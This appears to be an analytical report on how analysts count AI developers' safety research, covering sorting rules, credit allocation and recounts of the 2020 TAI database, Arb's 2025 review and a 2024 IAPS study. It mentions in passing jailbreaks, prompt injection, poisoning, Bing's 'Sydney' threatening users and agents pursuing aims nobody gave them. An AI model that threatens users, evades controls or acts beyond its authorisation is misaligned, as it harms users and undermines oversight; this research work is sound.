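# Counting product-reliability work in estimates of AI developers' safety investment

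## What is counted as safety investment, and where product reliability falls

An AI developer's safety investment is the money, staff time and computing power it spends on keeping its systems from causing harm. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ people for this work, and outsiders want to know how much each company does. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that a funder who ignores what the companies are researching may pay for work they are already doing.

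Safety investment is hard to estimate, partly because much of the work has two uses. Product-reliability work is research or engineering that makes an AI product correctly and dependably do what its customers need. A company would pay for most of it even without considering disasters, since unreliable products do not sell, but some of it may also prevent serious harm. Border work is work that some analysts count as safety and others count as product work or capability work, which makes models more able in general. It is chiefly work on hallucination, robustness and agent guardrails, and only broad counts of safety work include it.

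### Inputs and outputs

Money, staff and computing power are inputs. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists the inputs that matter for a safety team: whether the team exists, its headcount, its computing power and its data-collection budget. With those figures, calculating safety's share of a developer's resources would take little more than division.

Developers rarely publish figures for their safety spending. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* puts Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went on computing power for research and development, $2.7 billion on computing power to run models for customers and $2.9 billion on staff. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to release detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026, and Epoch AI sorts their spending under the same headings plus "other". There is no separate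 heading for safety, so a safety researcher's salary falls under staff and her experiments fall under computing. Disclosure in general has also declined. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much they reveal, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with computing resources among the major gaps.

Analysts count what they can see, which is mostly papers and job titles. Bibliometric studies, which count and classify publications, measure research output. Job titles are closer to a measure of input, though a title does not show how someone spends their working time.

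The number of papers a company publishes is only a loose measure of its research spending. Delaney and colleagues note that a company might keep safety research to itself because the results could help a competitor or a foreign government, or because nobody wants the trouble of writing a paper. Secrecy also varies by subject. They consider interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, relatively unproblematic to publish, whereas some robustness research could teach attackers how to defeat the defences. A paper count may therefore understate robustness work in particular, which makes up much of the work on the border between safety and product reliability.

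The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* is a scorecard that grades companies on their conduct in areas such as risk assessment and governance. A company could earn a good grade with either a large or a small safety budget.

### What customers gain, and what harm the work might prevent

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Reducing hallucinations gives customers a model they can rely on for legal or medical questions and helps companies avoid lawsuits. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that hallucinations in legal content have already created significant liability risks. The wider harm is clearest where people act on a model's reports without checking them. Power grid operators, for example, could miss a fault if an AI system gave them false information about the grid. Some researchers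 also hope that methods for getting truthful reports out of models will one day expose a system with harmful plans. That hope has more to do with honesty than accuracy, since a model can be wrong without deceiving anyone.

Robustness means holding up on unusual inputs or under deliberate attack. Developers can use a robust system in higher-stakes settings such as surgery or driving, and it is less likely to embarrass them, as Bing Chat embarrassed Microsoft in 2023 when its alter ego "Sydney" threatened users. Robustness can also stop a malicious user from getting help with a biological weapon through a clever prompt. Delaney and colleagues add that many plans for controlling advanced AI depend on robustness, because they have one system check another's work and fail if the supervised system can manipulate its supervisor.

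Agent guardrails are filters, permissions and checks that keep an AI agent within what its users have authorised it to do. An agent carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's files. Guardrails protect customers by, for example, stopping an agent with access to a company's accounts from deleting them or sending them to a stranger. They apply the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the permissions and power that its task requires. Hendrycks and Mazeika list this among the standard design principles of safety-critical industries. The same limits would contain an agent that a criminal had hijacked, or one that had begun to pursue an aim nobody gave it.

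Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give more of the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique. It makes a model less likely to insult users or give advice on committing crimes, but Delaney and colleagues say its largest benefit is making models much more helpful. They conclude that there is no clear boundary between safety research and capability research.

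### Six choices in any count

Counting safety work requires six decisions, and studies differ on all of them: which items to collect, what counts as one item, which items count as safety, who gets credit for shared work, how much weight to give each item, and what total to divide by.

A gap in data collection can distort the estimates based on it. Finke (2026), in *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. He had a language model judge from each title whether the item was about safety, and found a clear downward trend in Anthropic's safety share. A reader then pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program had apparently not visited. Finke replied that he would have to make a second version. Until someone adds the missing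 posts, it is hard to know how much of the decline is real.

Estimates also depend on what counts as one item. Finke says the biggest fault of his analysis is that he treated every output as an identical unit, even though an entry in a paper index and a post on a company's front page can represent very different amounts of work. The choice of what to count can even reverse a trend. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) covers research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. It shows formal technical papers from safety-focused organisations falling from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. With blog posts included, the total rose, although Riedel and Deibel caution that a typical blog post is a smaller piece of research than a typical paper and that they collected posts haphazardly.

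The sorting rule is the test an analyst uses to decide whether a paper or an employee counts as safety. It determines how borderline work is classified, and its main versions are discussed separately below.

Researchers from several institutions often write a paper together, so estimates depend on how credit is divided. Strauss and colleagues use fractional authorship, which credits each institution with a share of the paper and its citations equal to its share of the authors. Riedel and Deibel split credit equally between organisations, however many authors each one supplied. Delaney and colleagues count a paper if its first author lists one of their three companies as an affiliation, or if the company has published the work on its own website. If three authors from one company and one from another write a paper, fractional authorship gives the companies 0.75 and 0.25 of it, an equal split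 gives them half each, and a first-author rule may give all of it to the company with one author.

An analyst can count every paper equally or weight papers by citations, and the choice affects how developers compare. In Strauss and colleagues' data on generative AI research as a whole, Google DeepMind has about 15 times as many papers as OpenAI (969 against 64, after fractional authorship) but only about four times as many citations. Riedel and Deibel found that papers on the border of their subject, such as those related to self-driving cars, have wider audiences and can dominate citation counts. A broad count weighted by citations may therefore depend heavily on border papers. Finke suggests weighting by the number of authors instead, which would at least measure effort more closely.

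The last choice is which total to divide by. Strauss and colleagues use all 9,439 generative AI papers in their sample, of which 1,178, or about 12%, concern safety and reliability. Delaney and colleagues use 80 safety papers and report the share that belongs to each type of safety research. Their percentages show how companies divide their safety research, but not how large it is compared with everything else.

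Even a total that covers all published research can mislead. Another reader of Finke's post objected that leading developers publish little of the work that makes their best models more capable, while Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models. Withholding capability work shrinks the total and makes a company's safety share look larger, while publishing chemistry or biology research makes it look smaller. This is a serious objection to any comparison of shares, and classifying the published papers better would not answer it.

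### Four sorting rules

Riedel and Deibel include a paper in their database if concern about transformative AI directly motivated it, and exclude it if someone would probably have written it anyway. They adopted this rule because two people could not review every paper that is merely relevant to safety. The rule excludes most product-reliability work, which companies already have reason to do for their customers. However, motives are hard to see from outside. One reader noticed that the database included a robustness paper with DeepMind co-authors but omitted another by the same lead author from the same year, which had four times the citations and no DeepMind co-author. He suspected that people who judge motives end up relying on an organisation's reputation. Riedel agreed that this could happen, and said he would now exclude most of the DeepMind papers in question too.

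An analyst can count safety research by topic, listing the subjects that belong to safety and ignoring why anyone studied them. In *How we define AI safety*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, includes research that is mainly about making AI systems do their intended job well, with few harmful side effects, in real-world use. This definition explicitly includes robustness but ordinarily excludes general improvements in accuracy. A topic rule is easy to repeat, and a program can apply it to thousands of papers, but the result depends on where the analyst draws the lines between topics. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a tracker of machine-learning conference papers, also sorts by topic but puts truthfulness, reliability and explainability in a separate class from AI safety. ETO acknowledges that no authoritative definition exists and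 asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates.

One way to classify work is by the team that did it, so a paper written by a safety team counts as a safety paper. This is often the only practical rule for counting staff, because outsiders may be able to find only job titles or team names. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) criticises this habit as "safety by association", in which work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is labelled safety by default, even if it would have been considered ordinary capability research with different authors. The rule can also miss safety work, such as when engineers in a product group build guardrails that prevent a disaster. A company could also raise its figure by moving a reliability team into its safety department without changing the team's work.

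Hendrycks and Mazeika propose judging safety research by its effect. It should improve safety more than it improves general capability. They ask researchers to measure a method's effect on both a safety goal and general ability, such as accuracy on a standard image test. For example, truthfulness can consist of accuracy, calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty. Greater accuracy is also greater capability, so they advise safety researchers to concentrate on calibration and honesty. They have a similar worry about training on human preferences, because users prefer smarter models.

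Ren and colleagues used this idea to test benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and tasks researchers use to compare models. They put 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks on a common scale and extracted the single component along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They used each model's position on this component as its capabilities score. They then calculated how closely the ranking of models by this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. They treated a correlation below 40% as low, where 100% would mean the two rankings were identical.

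Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, had an 81.2% correlation with model capability, so a developer could expect a better score just from building a more capable model. The correlation for an older robustness benchmark was 81.5%. For resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, the correlation was between −28% and −43% on three sets of attacks, so more capable models tended to resist somewhat worse. The effect rule therefore does not classify all robustness research the same way.

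These results are of limited use for sorting papers because they concern benchmarks and come from models available by 2024. A paper could still reduce hallucinations without changing a model's general ability, and so pass Hendrycks and Mazeika's test. To sort a company's whole output by effect, an analyst would need measurements of both safety and general ability for every paper, which titles and abstracts seldom supply.

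### When a broad count changes the order

Suppose a developer has T items in total, of which N are safety work under any reasonable rule and B are border work. Its narrow share is N/T, and its broad share is (N+B)/T, which is the narrow share plus B/T.

The broad share is never lower than the narrow one, so a developer that wants to look committed to safety has a reason to prefer the broad share. If developer X leads developer Y on the narrow share (N/T), Y overtakes X on the broad share exactly when Y's lead in border work as a fraction of output (B/T) is greater than X's lead on the narrow share. If border work makes up the same fraction of output at both developers, however large, the broad count raises their shares by the same amount and the order doesn't change.

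The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Developer X | Developer Y |
|---|---|---|
| All items (T) | 100 | 200 |
| Safety items (N) | 30 | 40 |
| Border items (B) | 5 | 40 |
| Narrow share, N/T | 30% | 20% |
| Broad share, (N+B)/T | 35% | 40% |

X leads Y by 10 percentage points on the narrow share. Border work is 5% of X's output and 20% of Y's, so counting it adds 15 points more to Y's share than to X's and puts Y 5 points ahead. If Y had 30 border items instead of 40, the two would be tied.

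An analyst could also count each border item as a fraction of a safety item. In this example, Y overtakes X once that fraction exceeds two thirds. At one half, X still leads 32.5% to 30%.

Unpublished work can reverse the ranking of X and Y even if the definition stays the same. If X had done another 60 pieces of capability research and kept them private, its true narrow share would be 30 out of 160, or just under 19%, and Y would be ahead even without counting border work.

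Y has more safety items than X on both the narrow count (40 to 30) and the broad count (80 to 35). Y produces more safety work because its total output is twice X's, but X devotes a larger share of its output to safety work in the narrow sense.

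## Lists drawn up by expert judgement, from 2020 to 2025

The most direct way to count safety research is to have people go through papers and decide which ones belong. The quality of such a list depends on their judgement, and the people who compiled the main lists have said openly that it is hard to find enough experts to help.

### Judging papers by their motive

Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel published the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* on 22 December 2020, partly to help donors assess organisations by their research. They aimed for near-complete coverage only of papers, books and reports produced from 2016 onwards by 17 organisations that focus at least partly on the safety of transformative AI, and listed about 360 such works. DeepMind and OpenAI were the only large AI developers among the 17. The database also holds about 570 other items, such as older work, blog posts and papers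 from other organisations.

Besides having the right motive, a paper had to be written for researchers and contribute something on the safety of transformative AI, not just its capabilities. The quality threshold was very low, and peer review was not required. A paper did not have to mention transformative AI, because Riedel and Deibel wanted to include researchers at institutions where the subject would seem too weird.

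The compilers did not automatically include research that was relevant to safety. They cited work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, because they thought capabilities and near-term safety motivated it. Yet they also listed robustness and verification as subjects within technical safety, so a robustness paper could be included or excluded depending on how they read its motive. They tagged papers that looked borderline on a first pass, which would let someone else recount the database with or without those papers.

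The compilers asked the 17 organisations for lists of their research, and almost all replied. They found most other papers through existing reviews and bibliographies. They generally credited a paper to DeepMind if any author listed DeepMind as an affiliation or the paper acknowledged DeepMind funding. A robustness paper with a single DeepMind co-author therefore had a good chance of reaching the compilers, much better than that of a similar paper from a university.

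### The dispute over robustness papers

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, objected in the comments on the day the database came out, and Riedel replied. Steinhardt's first example was two robustness papers led by Dan Hendrycks. The database included *AugMix*, which had DeepMind co-authors, but not *Common Corruptions and Perturbations*.

Steinhardt then named two missing papers from Zico Kolter's research group, one by Eric Wong and one by Jeremy Cohen. Both offer ways to guarantee that small changes to an input cannot change a model's answer. The database did include a similar paper that Steinhardt had written with Aditi Raghunathan, and he said he could not see why his paper was included and theirs were not. The sorting was therefore inconsistent among academic papers too, in this case in Steinhardt's favour. He acknowledged that he was biased, since he was arguing for more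 recognition of Raghunathan and Hendrycks.

Riedel replied that the database favoured safety organisations rather than large ones, and that small organisations were more likely to answer his emails. He added the papers by Hendrycks, Wong and Cohen, but guessed that they would be removed at the next yearly review, because researchers would probably have written them anyway for near-term reasons.

Steinhardt answered that if Wong's and Cohen's papers were removed, about half of the DeepMind papers should be too, because they were on almost identical topics and some were follow-ups to Wong's work. Riedel agreed that he would drop most of those as well. If Steinhardt meant half of everything listed for DeepMind, dropping most of that half would remove between a quarter and a half of the company's total. Riedel suspected that the database had similar inconsistencies for OpenAI, but neither man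 estimated how many, so the effect on the comparison between the two developers is unclear.

They also disagreed about the rule itself. Steinhardt accepted that similar papers would probably have appeared within three years, but thought it unreasonable to exclude a paper on those grounds, since most of the included papers from DeepMind and from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, would fail the same test. He agreed that donors should be less excited about work that would soon have happened anyway, but said this had little to do with motive.

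Riedel conceded that judging motive could favour certain organisations, but explained that by "motivation" he meant whether a topic was unusually likely to lead to results on the safety of transformative AI, not whether an author was altruistic. This definition answers part of Steinhardt's objection, since compilers do not have to guess an author's private reasons. However, they do have to predict where a line of research will lead, which takes more technical knowledge than reading a paper's introduction. Riedel said neither he nor Deibel had that expertise.

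### Neural-network verification as a test case

Verification means proving mathematically that a neural network will behave as required for every input within some range. It matters to customers, who want dependable products, and several people concerned about transformative AI are also interested in it. In the comments on the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Steinhardt used verification to test Riedel's rule.

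Steinhardt imagined a small group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, writing papers on verification that academics mostly ignored. He expected that the database would reliably include them. In reality, verification is popular among academics, which he credited to two early papers, one by Wong and Kolter and one by Raghunathan and colleagues. He thought this was strictly better than the imagined case, so it made little sense to include MIRI's hypothetical papers and leave out the ones that had succeeded in interesting academics.

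Riedel admitted that the database might well do this. MIRI's papers would probably explain how verification relates to transformative AI, which would make the connection easier for him to see but might also lead him, as a non-expert, to overestimate it. His solution was to leave out MIRI's hypothetical papers as well.

That makes the rule consistent, but it also means a line of research would drop out of the count once enough people wanted it for other reasons, even if it was just as useful for safety as before. This is a small problem for donors, because they don't need to fund research that thrives without their money. It is a bigger problem for anyone estimating how much an AI developer does to prevent harm, because a company's robustness work would stop counting as soon as its customers began asking for it.

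Steinhardt didn't want to include every paper on robustness or verification either. He suggested including at least the early work that opened up an important line of research, such as the first papers on adversarial examples. The two early verification papers would qualify under this rule, but DeepMind's follow-ups would need some other reason to be included. DeepMind would therefore probably lose some of its robustness papers if either man's rule were applied evenly.

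Steinhardt's rule is also harder to apply. It can take years to learn which papers opened up a field, while donors want to know about recent work. Riedel liked the idea but said he could not tell from the abstracts that the two verification papers were notable. A citation count would not be enough, because he would need to know how often papers on transformative AI safety in particular had cited them. The database was a side project, and he asked for experts who would judge batches of papers against fixed criteria.

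### Collaborations, quality and company size

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, later compiled a list of research from leading AI companies in 2023 and 2024 that is relevant to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He drew partly on the list of papers by Delaney and colleagues, whose definition of safety covers large-scale risks from misuse and accidents. He said his own selection was pickier and more focused on existential risk. A paper on reducing false answers in a customer-service chatbot would probably not qualify. Robustness research is harder to classify, and Stein-Perlman acknowledged that his choices were somewhat inconsistent and the boundary unclear.

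He mostly ignored collaborations between companies and outside researchers, including work from MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. He had no principled policy on this and called the situation "pretty bad". Ignoring joint work undercounts the safety research of companies that do much of it with outsiders. Riedel and Deibel would have given those companies at least a share of the credit.

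Stein-Perlman had planned to ask AI safety researchers to score every paper, so that he could compare companies on the quality of their research as well as the amount. A plain count treats all papers equally, though some are much more valuable than others. Scores might also have made borderline work easier to handle, since a robustness paper with a modest safety benefit could have received a modest score instead of being either counted in full or left out. He dropped the plan for the time being, largely because he expected trouble finding scorers.

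He thought that even good scores would not have measured a company's commitment to safety, because most of the credit for safety research belongs to the researchers. Companies help by paying researchers and giving them access to powerful models, but they also do harm by making them publish less. He concluded that the value of a company's research mostly shows whether good researchers want to work there.

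He also argued that a smaller company deserves more credit than a larger one for publishing the same amount of safety research, but he made no adjustment because he found company size too hard to measure. The adjustment could matter more than the treatment of border work. Suppose two companies each publish 20 safety papers, but one has 1,000 employees and the other has 4,000. The smaller company has 20 papers per thousand employees and the larger one has five. The larger company would need 60 more papers to match the smaller one's rate, and its border work may include far fewer than that.

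### How the 2025 shallow review found its papers

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), by the research consultancy Arb Research, is a much longer list, with about 800 links. It also selects work by its aims, defining AI safety as technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. It leaves out policy, misuse and computer security, along with work close to products, such as technical standards.

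With a few exceptions, the review covers the year to 30 November 2025. Arb Research gathered more than 3,000 links from several places:

- preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract;
- all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers;
- posts on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two websites where safety researchers publish informally;
- conference pages, workshops and a year of Twitter posts.

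A language model discarded links that looked irrelevant and assigned the others to research areas. It made systematic omissions, so the team loosened the filter, then checked and re-sorted the remaining links by hand. They asked ten friends in AI safety to review the draft and 50 researchers to check the parts closest to their own work. The team said they were specialists in almost none of the subjects and had spent only about two hours on each entry.

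This search favours some kinds of research before anyone judges a paper. A paper about hallucination or robustness can use none of the three search phrases, and the review would then have to find it another way. Including everything by 120 chosen researchers also favours the companies that employ them. The 2020 database had a similar problem, since it covered chosen organisations much better than others.

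The entries also contain mistakes. The review lists one paper on inoculation prompting, a training technique, twice, with a different first author each time. A reader also reported that three entries had working links but titles that did not match any real paper. Such errors could mislead anyone who uses authors' names to assign papers to companies.

The review's link count is also a poor measure of the field's growth. The count rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and then to 800, but Arb Research estimates that the field is growing by only around 20% a year, which would have brought 300 links to 360. Most of the latest increase probably came from a more thorough search, which the team acknowledges as one of the causes.

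### Recounting the review without border work

Arb Research lists 21 outputs for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 13 for OpenAI and six for Meta. It lists none for xAI, whose teams it describes as nominally focused on misuse, which is outside the review's scope. OpenAI's figure may be low because, as Arb notes, much of the company's public safety work now appears in its system cards, which describe a new model and the tests it went through. A system card can run to 60 pages and contain several studies' worth of work.

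The review leaves out misuse and products but includes a good deal of borderline work. One of its categories is safeguards, which are filters, monitors and other defences that operate while a model is in use. One of their stated purposes is to monitor for misuse. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), the website version of the list, includes in this category *Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic paper on defending models against jailbreaks, and *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, on protecting AI agents from hostile instructions hidden in the material they read. Both defences are useful to companies selling AI products.

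Work on hallucination appears much less often. The review's section on synthetic data includes a paper on training models to be more factual, but the review doesn't list it under any developer. It includes more work on honesty and lie detection, which are separate from accuracy.

The table below shows a recount of the developers' outputs that excludes the clearest borderline items. The recount covers 42 of the 54 outputs, including all of Google DeepMind's, and is based on their titles.

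| Developer | Outputs listed | Outputs sorted | Clear border items | Total without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 21 | 15 | 2 | 19 |
| Google DeepMind | 14 | 14 | 1 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 13 | 9 | 1 | 12 |
| Meta | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Anthropic's two border items are *Constitutional Classifiers* and a paper on poisoning attacks, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Google DeepMind's is a paper on training models to resist jailbreaks and to stop flattering users. OpenAI's is about making models more robust by using extra computing power when they answer. Meta has one paper on making refusals harder to defeat and another on the security of AI agents.

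The order of the four companies stays the same, and the other 12 outputs could not reverse it. If all 12 were border work, Anthropic would fall to 13 and tie with Google DeepMind, while OpenAI would have eight and Meta two. Meta loses a third of its outputs, the largest proportion in the table, but it was already last.

Some titles are harder to classify. Two Anthropic papers, one on monitoring agents for sabotage and one on forecasting rare model behaviours, could help a company sell more dependable products. OpenAI's work on teaching models to reason about safety rules before answering, a Google DeepMind post on steering its Gemini models and a Meta paper on training agents to collaborate for safety could also count as border work. If these five items were also excluded, Anthropic would have 17 outputs, Google DeepMind 12, OpenAI 11 and Meta three. Anthropic would then fall behind Google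 DeepMind only if all six of its unsorted outputs were also border work.

A broader count doesn't change the order at the top either. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* has several authors from Google DeepMind but is missing from the company's own list of 14. Adding it would bring Google DeepMind to 15, still well below Anthropic's 21. The website's safeguards category also has two papers that share several authors with *Constitutional Classifiers*, so crediting companies with everything in that category would probably raise Anthropic's count too.

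What counts as one output affects the totals for Google DeepMind and OpenAI about as much as the treatment of border work does. OpenAI's list contains two items by Miles Wang and colleagues on how misaligned behaviour spreads, which appear to be a paper and a company post about the same research. Google DeepMind's list contains its long paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence and a shorter post on the same subject. Merging each pair would lower each company's total by one, the same drop as in the table.

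## The 2024 study of 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, used fixed search rules to find 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had released between January 2022 and July 2024. Arb Research, working a year later, collected links from wherever its team could find them. The IAPS team put each paper into one category, then asked what reasons a company would have to do that kind of research. They published their corrected results in September 2024.

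The study is now two years old, so it is a baseline rather than a description of the companies' current work. Other analysts have reused it, including Strauss and colleagues, who used its dataset as a source of papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

### Which papers qualified

Delaney and colleagues define safe AI development as developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. This is broader than alignment, which generally means making a system act as its developer intends. Papers qualify based on their subject, regardless of motive, so a robustness paper that a company wrote for its customers still counts if it could help prevent a large-scale accident or misuse.

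The team went through posts on the three companies' websites by hand, looking for links to relevant research. They also wrote a program to search arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author from one of the companies. A paper with none of those terms in its title could therefore be included only if the company had linked to it. The team judged each paper from its title and abstract, and read further if they were unsure.

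Some of the companies' websites are harder to search than others. When Finke later collected publications for *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, Google DeepMind's index went back only to 2023. If that was already true in 2024, the team would have had to find most of the company's 2022 papers by title.

The study includes Google Brain's research only from April 2023, when Google merged the group with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. A robustness paper by the group's researchers would therefore not count if it came out in 2022, but could count if it came out in late 2023. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that Meta, Microsoft and the rest of Google would have qualified as leading developers on some measures, but they included only the three companies they considered furthest ahead.

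### Eleven categories, two of them empty

The team created 11 categories after reading existing research agendas and consulting experts. It assigned each paper to the category that fitted best, though many papers touch on several subjects.

| Category | Aim of the research | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's preferences, even where people struggle to judge the answers | 31 |
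| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal workings into concepts people can understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep performance acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce any tendency to accumulate power and resources | 3 |
| Honest AI | Get models to report accurately what they believe and how they reason | 3 |
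| Safety by design | Find fundamentally safer ways to build AI, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple models with a dangerous trait in order to study it | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned | 0 |

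Robustness is the only kind of work on the border between safety and product reliability that has its own category. Delaney and colleagues discuss hallucination under honest AI, as a commercial reason to make models more honest. Agent guardrails have no obvious place. Work on controlling untrusted AIs also relies on checks and limits, but it starts from the possibility that a model may be inclined to do something its developer doesn't want. A permission system that stops an agent from accidentally deleting the wrong files would be useful even if the model had no such inclination. The closest thing to a guardrail in the study is a fail-safe, such as a chatbot that declines to comment in an unfamiliar situation, which the team discuss under robustness.

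The team put each paper in a single category, and that choice can determine whether a narrow count includes the paper. OpenAI's GPT-4o model suggested categories, which the team reviewed and sometimes changed. One paper covered prover-verifier games, in which one model learns to write solutions that another can check. GPT-4o's labels for it included interpretability, but the team chose human feedback. An analyst who excludes human feedback would therefore drop this paper, but could have kept it if the team had chosen interpretability.

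A category could be empty even if a company had worked on that subject. DeepMind, for example, had a team working on game theory and interactions between agents, and had helped develop Melting Pot, a set of tests of how well AI agents cooperate. The search missed research of this kind when the first author worked elsewhere, the company's website didn't link to the paper, or the title contained none of the search terms.

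### What the scope leaves out

Delaney and colleagues were interested in how companies develop safe systems, so they excluded work on reducing the risks of systems already in use. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a released model and publishes a method for fixing it may get no credit. They also excluded research on preventing the theft of models and on using AI to strengthen society's defences against threats such as cyberattacks. All of this work could prevent serious harm, and fixing released products is a large part of keeping them reliable.

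The restriction to large-scale risks also excludes many papers on everyday harms. The safety evaluations category covers tests for dangerous abilities, such as designing a biological weapon, but not tests for privacy violations, stereotypes or hate speech. Similarly, the team counted unlearning research on removing dangerous knowledge, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon, but excluded research on removing personal information about people in a model's training data. AI companies had published papers on both kinds of unlearning.

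However, the study does not treat everyday harms entirely consistently. It excludes a paper that measures how often chatbots produce hate speech, but may count a paper on improving RLHF even if its main practical effect is to make chatbots less offensive. This matters for the total because the human feedback category is by far the largest.

### What companies gain from each kind of research

Companies don't publish everything they do, so Delaney and colleagues also examined their incentives. If a company has strong reasons to study a subject, it may be doing more than its papers suggest, and it will probably continue without outside funding. They considered reputation, regulation and whether the research also makes the company's AI systems more useful. They left out the values of staff and leaders because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice between subjects. They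 also thought that profit might matter more as the stakes rose.

Usefulness is the incentive closest to product reliability. It is strongest for work on human feedback, because RLHF makes models much more helpful. Robustness can lower a system's best performance by making it more cautious, but the team thought this would often be worthwhile and expected robustness to be key to selling AI for high-stakes uses. More honest models would also be more dependable and could open new markets such as medical diagnosis and financial analysis.

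The commercial benefits of interpretability and safety evaluations are less direct. Understanding how models work might make it easier to build better ones, though nobody knows which abilities would result. To test whether a model can do something dangerous, researchers often have to give it extra training or tools so that it performs as well as possible. In doing so, they may learn how to make models more capable in general.

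The four other categories with papers offer companies little in the way of better products:

- Limits on power-seeking could make an agent less valuable, because a system that manages a supply chain, for example, has to plan ahead and pursue its goals persistently.
- Systems that are safe by design may be less capable than ordinary ones, at least at first.
- Unlearning makes a model no better at its tasks, though a less risky model can go to more customers.
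- Model organisms are simpler than the best models, so they teach researchers less about improving those models.

These judgements could also be used to sort the papers. Leaving out the three categories with the clearest commercial benefits (human feedback, robustness and honest AI) would reduce the count from 80 papers to 36. Leaving out interpretability and safety evaluations as well, because they might indirectly improve products, would reduce it to eight. An analyst who counts only research with no commercial use would conclude that the three developers published eight safety papers in 31 months. That rule seems too strict, since the 72 excluded papers include most of what the companies published on understanding their models and testing them for danger.

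Reputation and regulation can also give companies reasons to do research that does not improve their products. Interpretability research helps a company recruit technical staff, and may help it comply with laws that require AI decisions to be explainable. Unlearning could help it meet European privacy rules. These incentives can also discourage some research, such as work on model organisms, because a company that has shown its models can be deceptive may face new regulation or find it harder to defend itself in court after an accident.

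Companies also have an incentive to design safety evaluations that their own models will pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought government and philanthropic support for work on evaluations would be valuable, regardless of how much the companies do. Counting papers cannot reveal this problem, because a paper on an easy test counts as much as a paper on a demanding one.

### Recounting the 80 papers

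The table below shows how the total and the shares of two other categories change when human feedback and robustness are left out.

| Papers counted | Total | Interpretability | Safety evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 80 | 24% | 11% |
| Without robustness | 70 | 27% | 13% |
| Without human feedback | 49 | 39% | 18% |
| Without either | 39 | 49% | 23% |

Leaving out human feedback changes the count about three times as much as leaving out robustness. Leaving out both removes just over half of the papers. The companies' safety research is mainly about training models on people's judgements in the broad count, but nearly half of it is about understanding the insides of models in the narrow one. Also leaving out the three papers on honest AI, some of which may really be about hallucination, would make little difference.

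Both ways of counting treat human feedback as a single block, but it ranges from methods that companies can use straight away, such as RLHF, to methods that were not yet useful for products in 2024, such as debate. In debate, two AI systems criticise each other's arguments so that a human judge can decide a question that would otherwise be too difficult. Researchers propose it for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods like RLHF because these bring benefits sooner. An analyst who sorted the 31 human-feedback papers individually would probably remove some and keep others, giving a total between 49 and 80 with robustness included, or between 39 and 70 without it.

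It is uncertain whether the recount changes the order of the companies. A chart in the study shows how much each company contributed to each category, but the only such number in the text is Anthropic's 12 interpretability papers. That is not enough to recount each company's papers exactly.

Anthropic probably leads the narrow count, which excludes human feedback and robustness. If it produced at least 12 of the 19 interpretability papers, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced at most seven between them. The narrow count includes only 20 papers outside interpretability. Even a rival that wrote all seven of the other interpretability papers would need at least six more of those 20 than Anthropic to overtake it, which is possible.

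The broad count adds 41 papers, which makes it much easier for a rival to catch up. If the choice of definition changes which company comes first, Anthropic most likely leads the narrow count and another company leads the broad one. Anthropic's strength in interpretability may also be weak evidence about commercial incentives. Delaney and colleagues suggest that it might come from the company's values and history.

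### A coding fault and an unexplained difference

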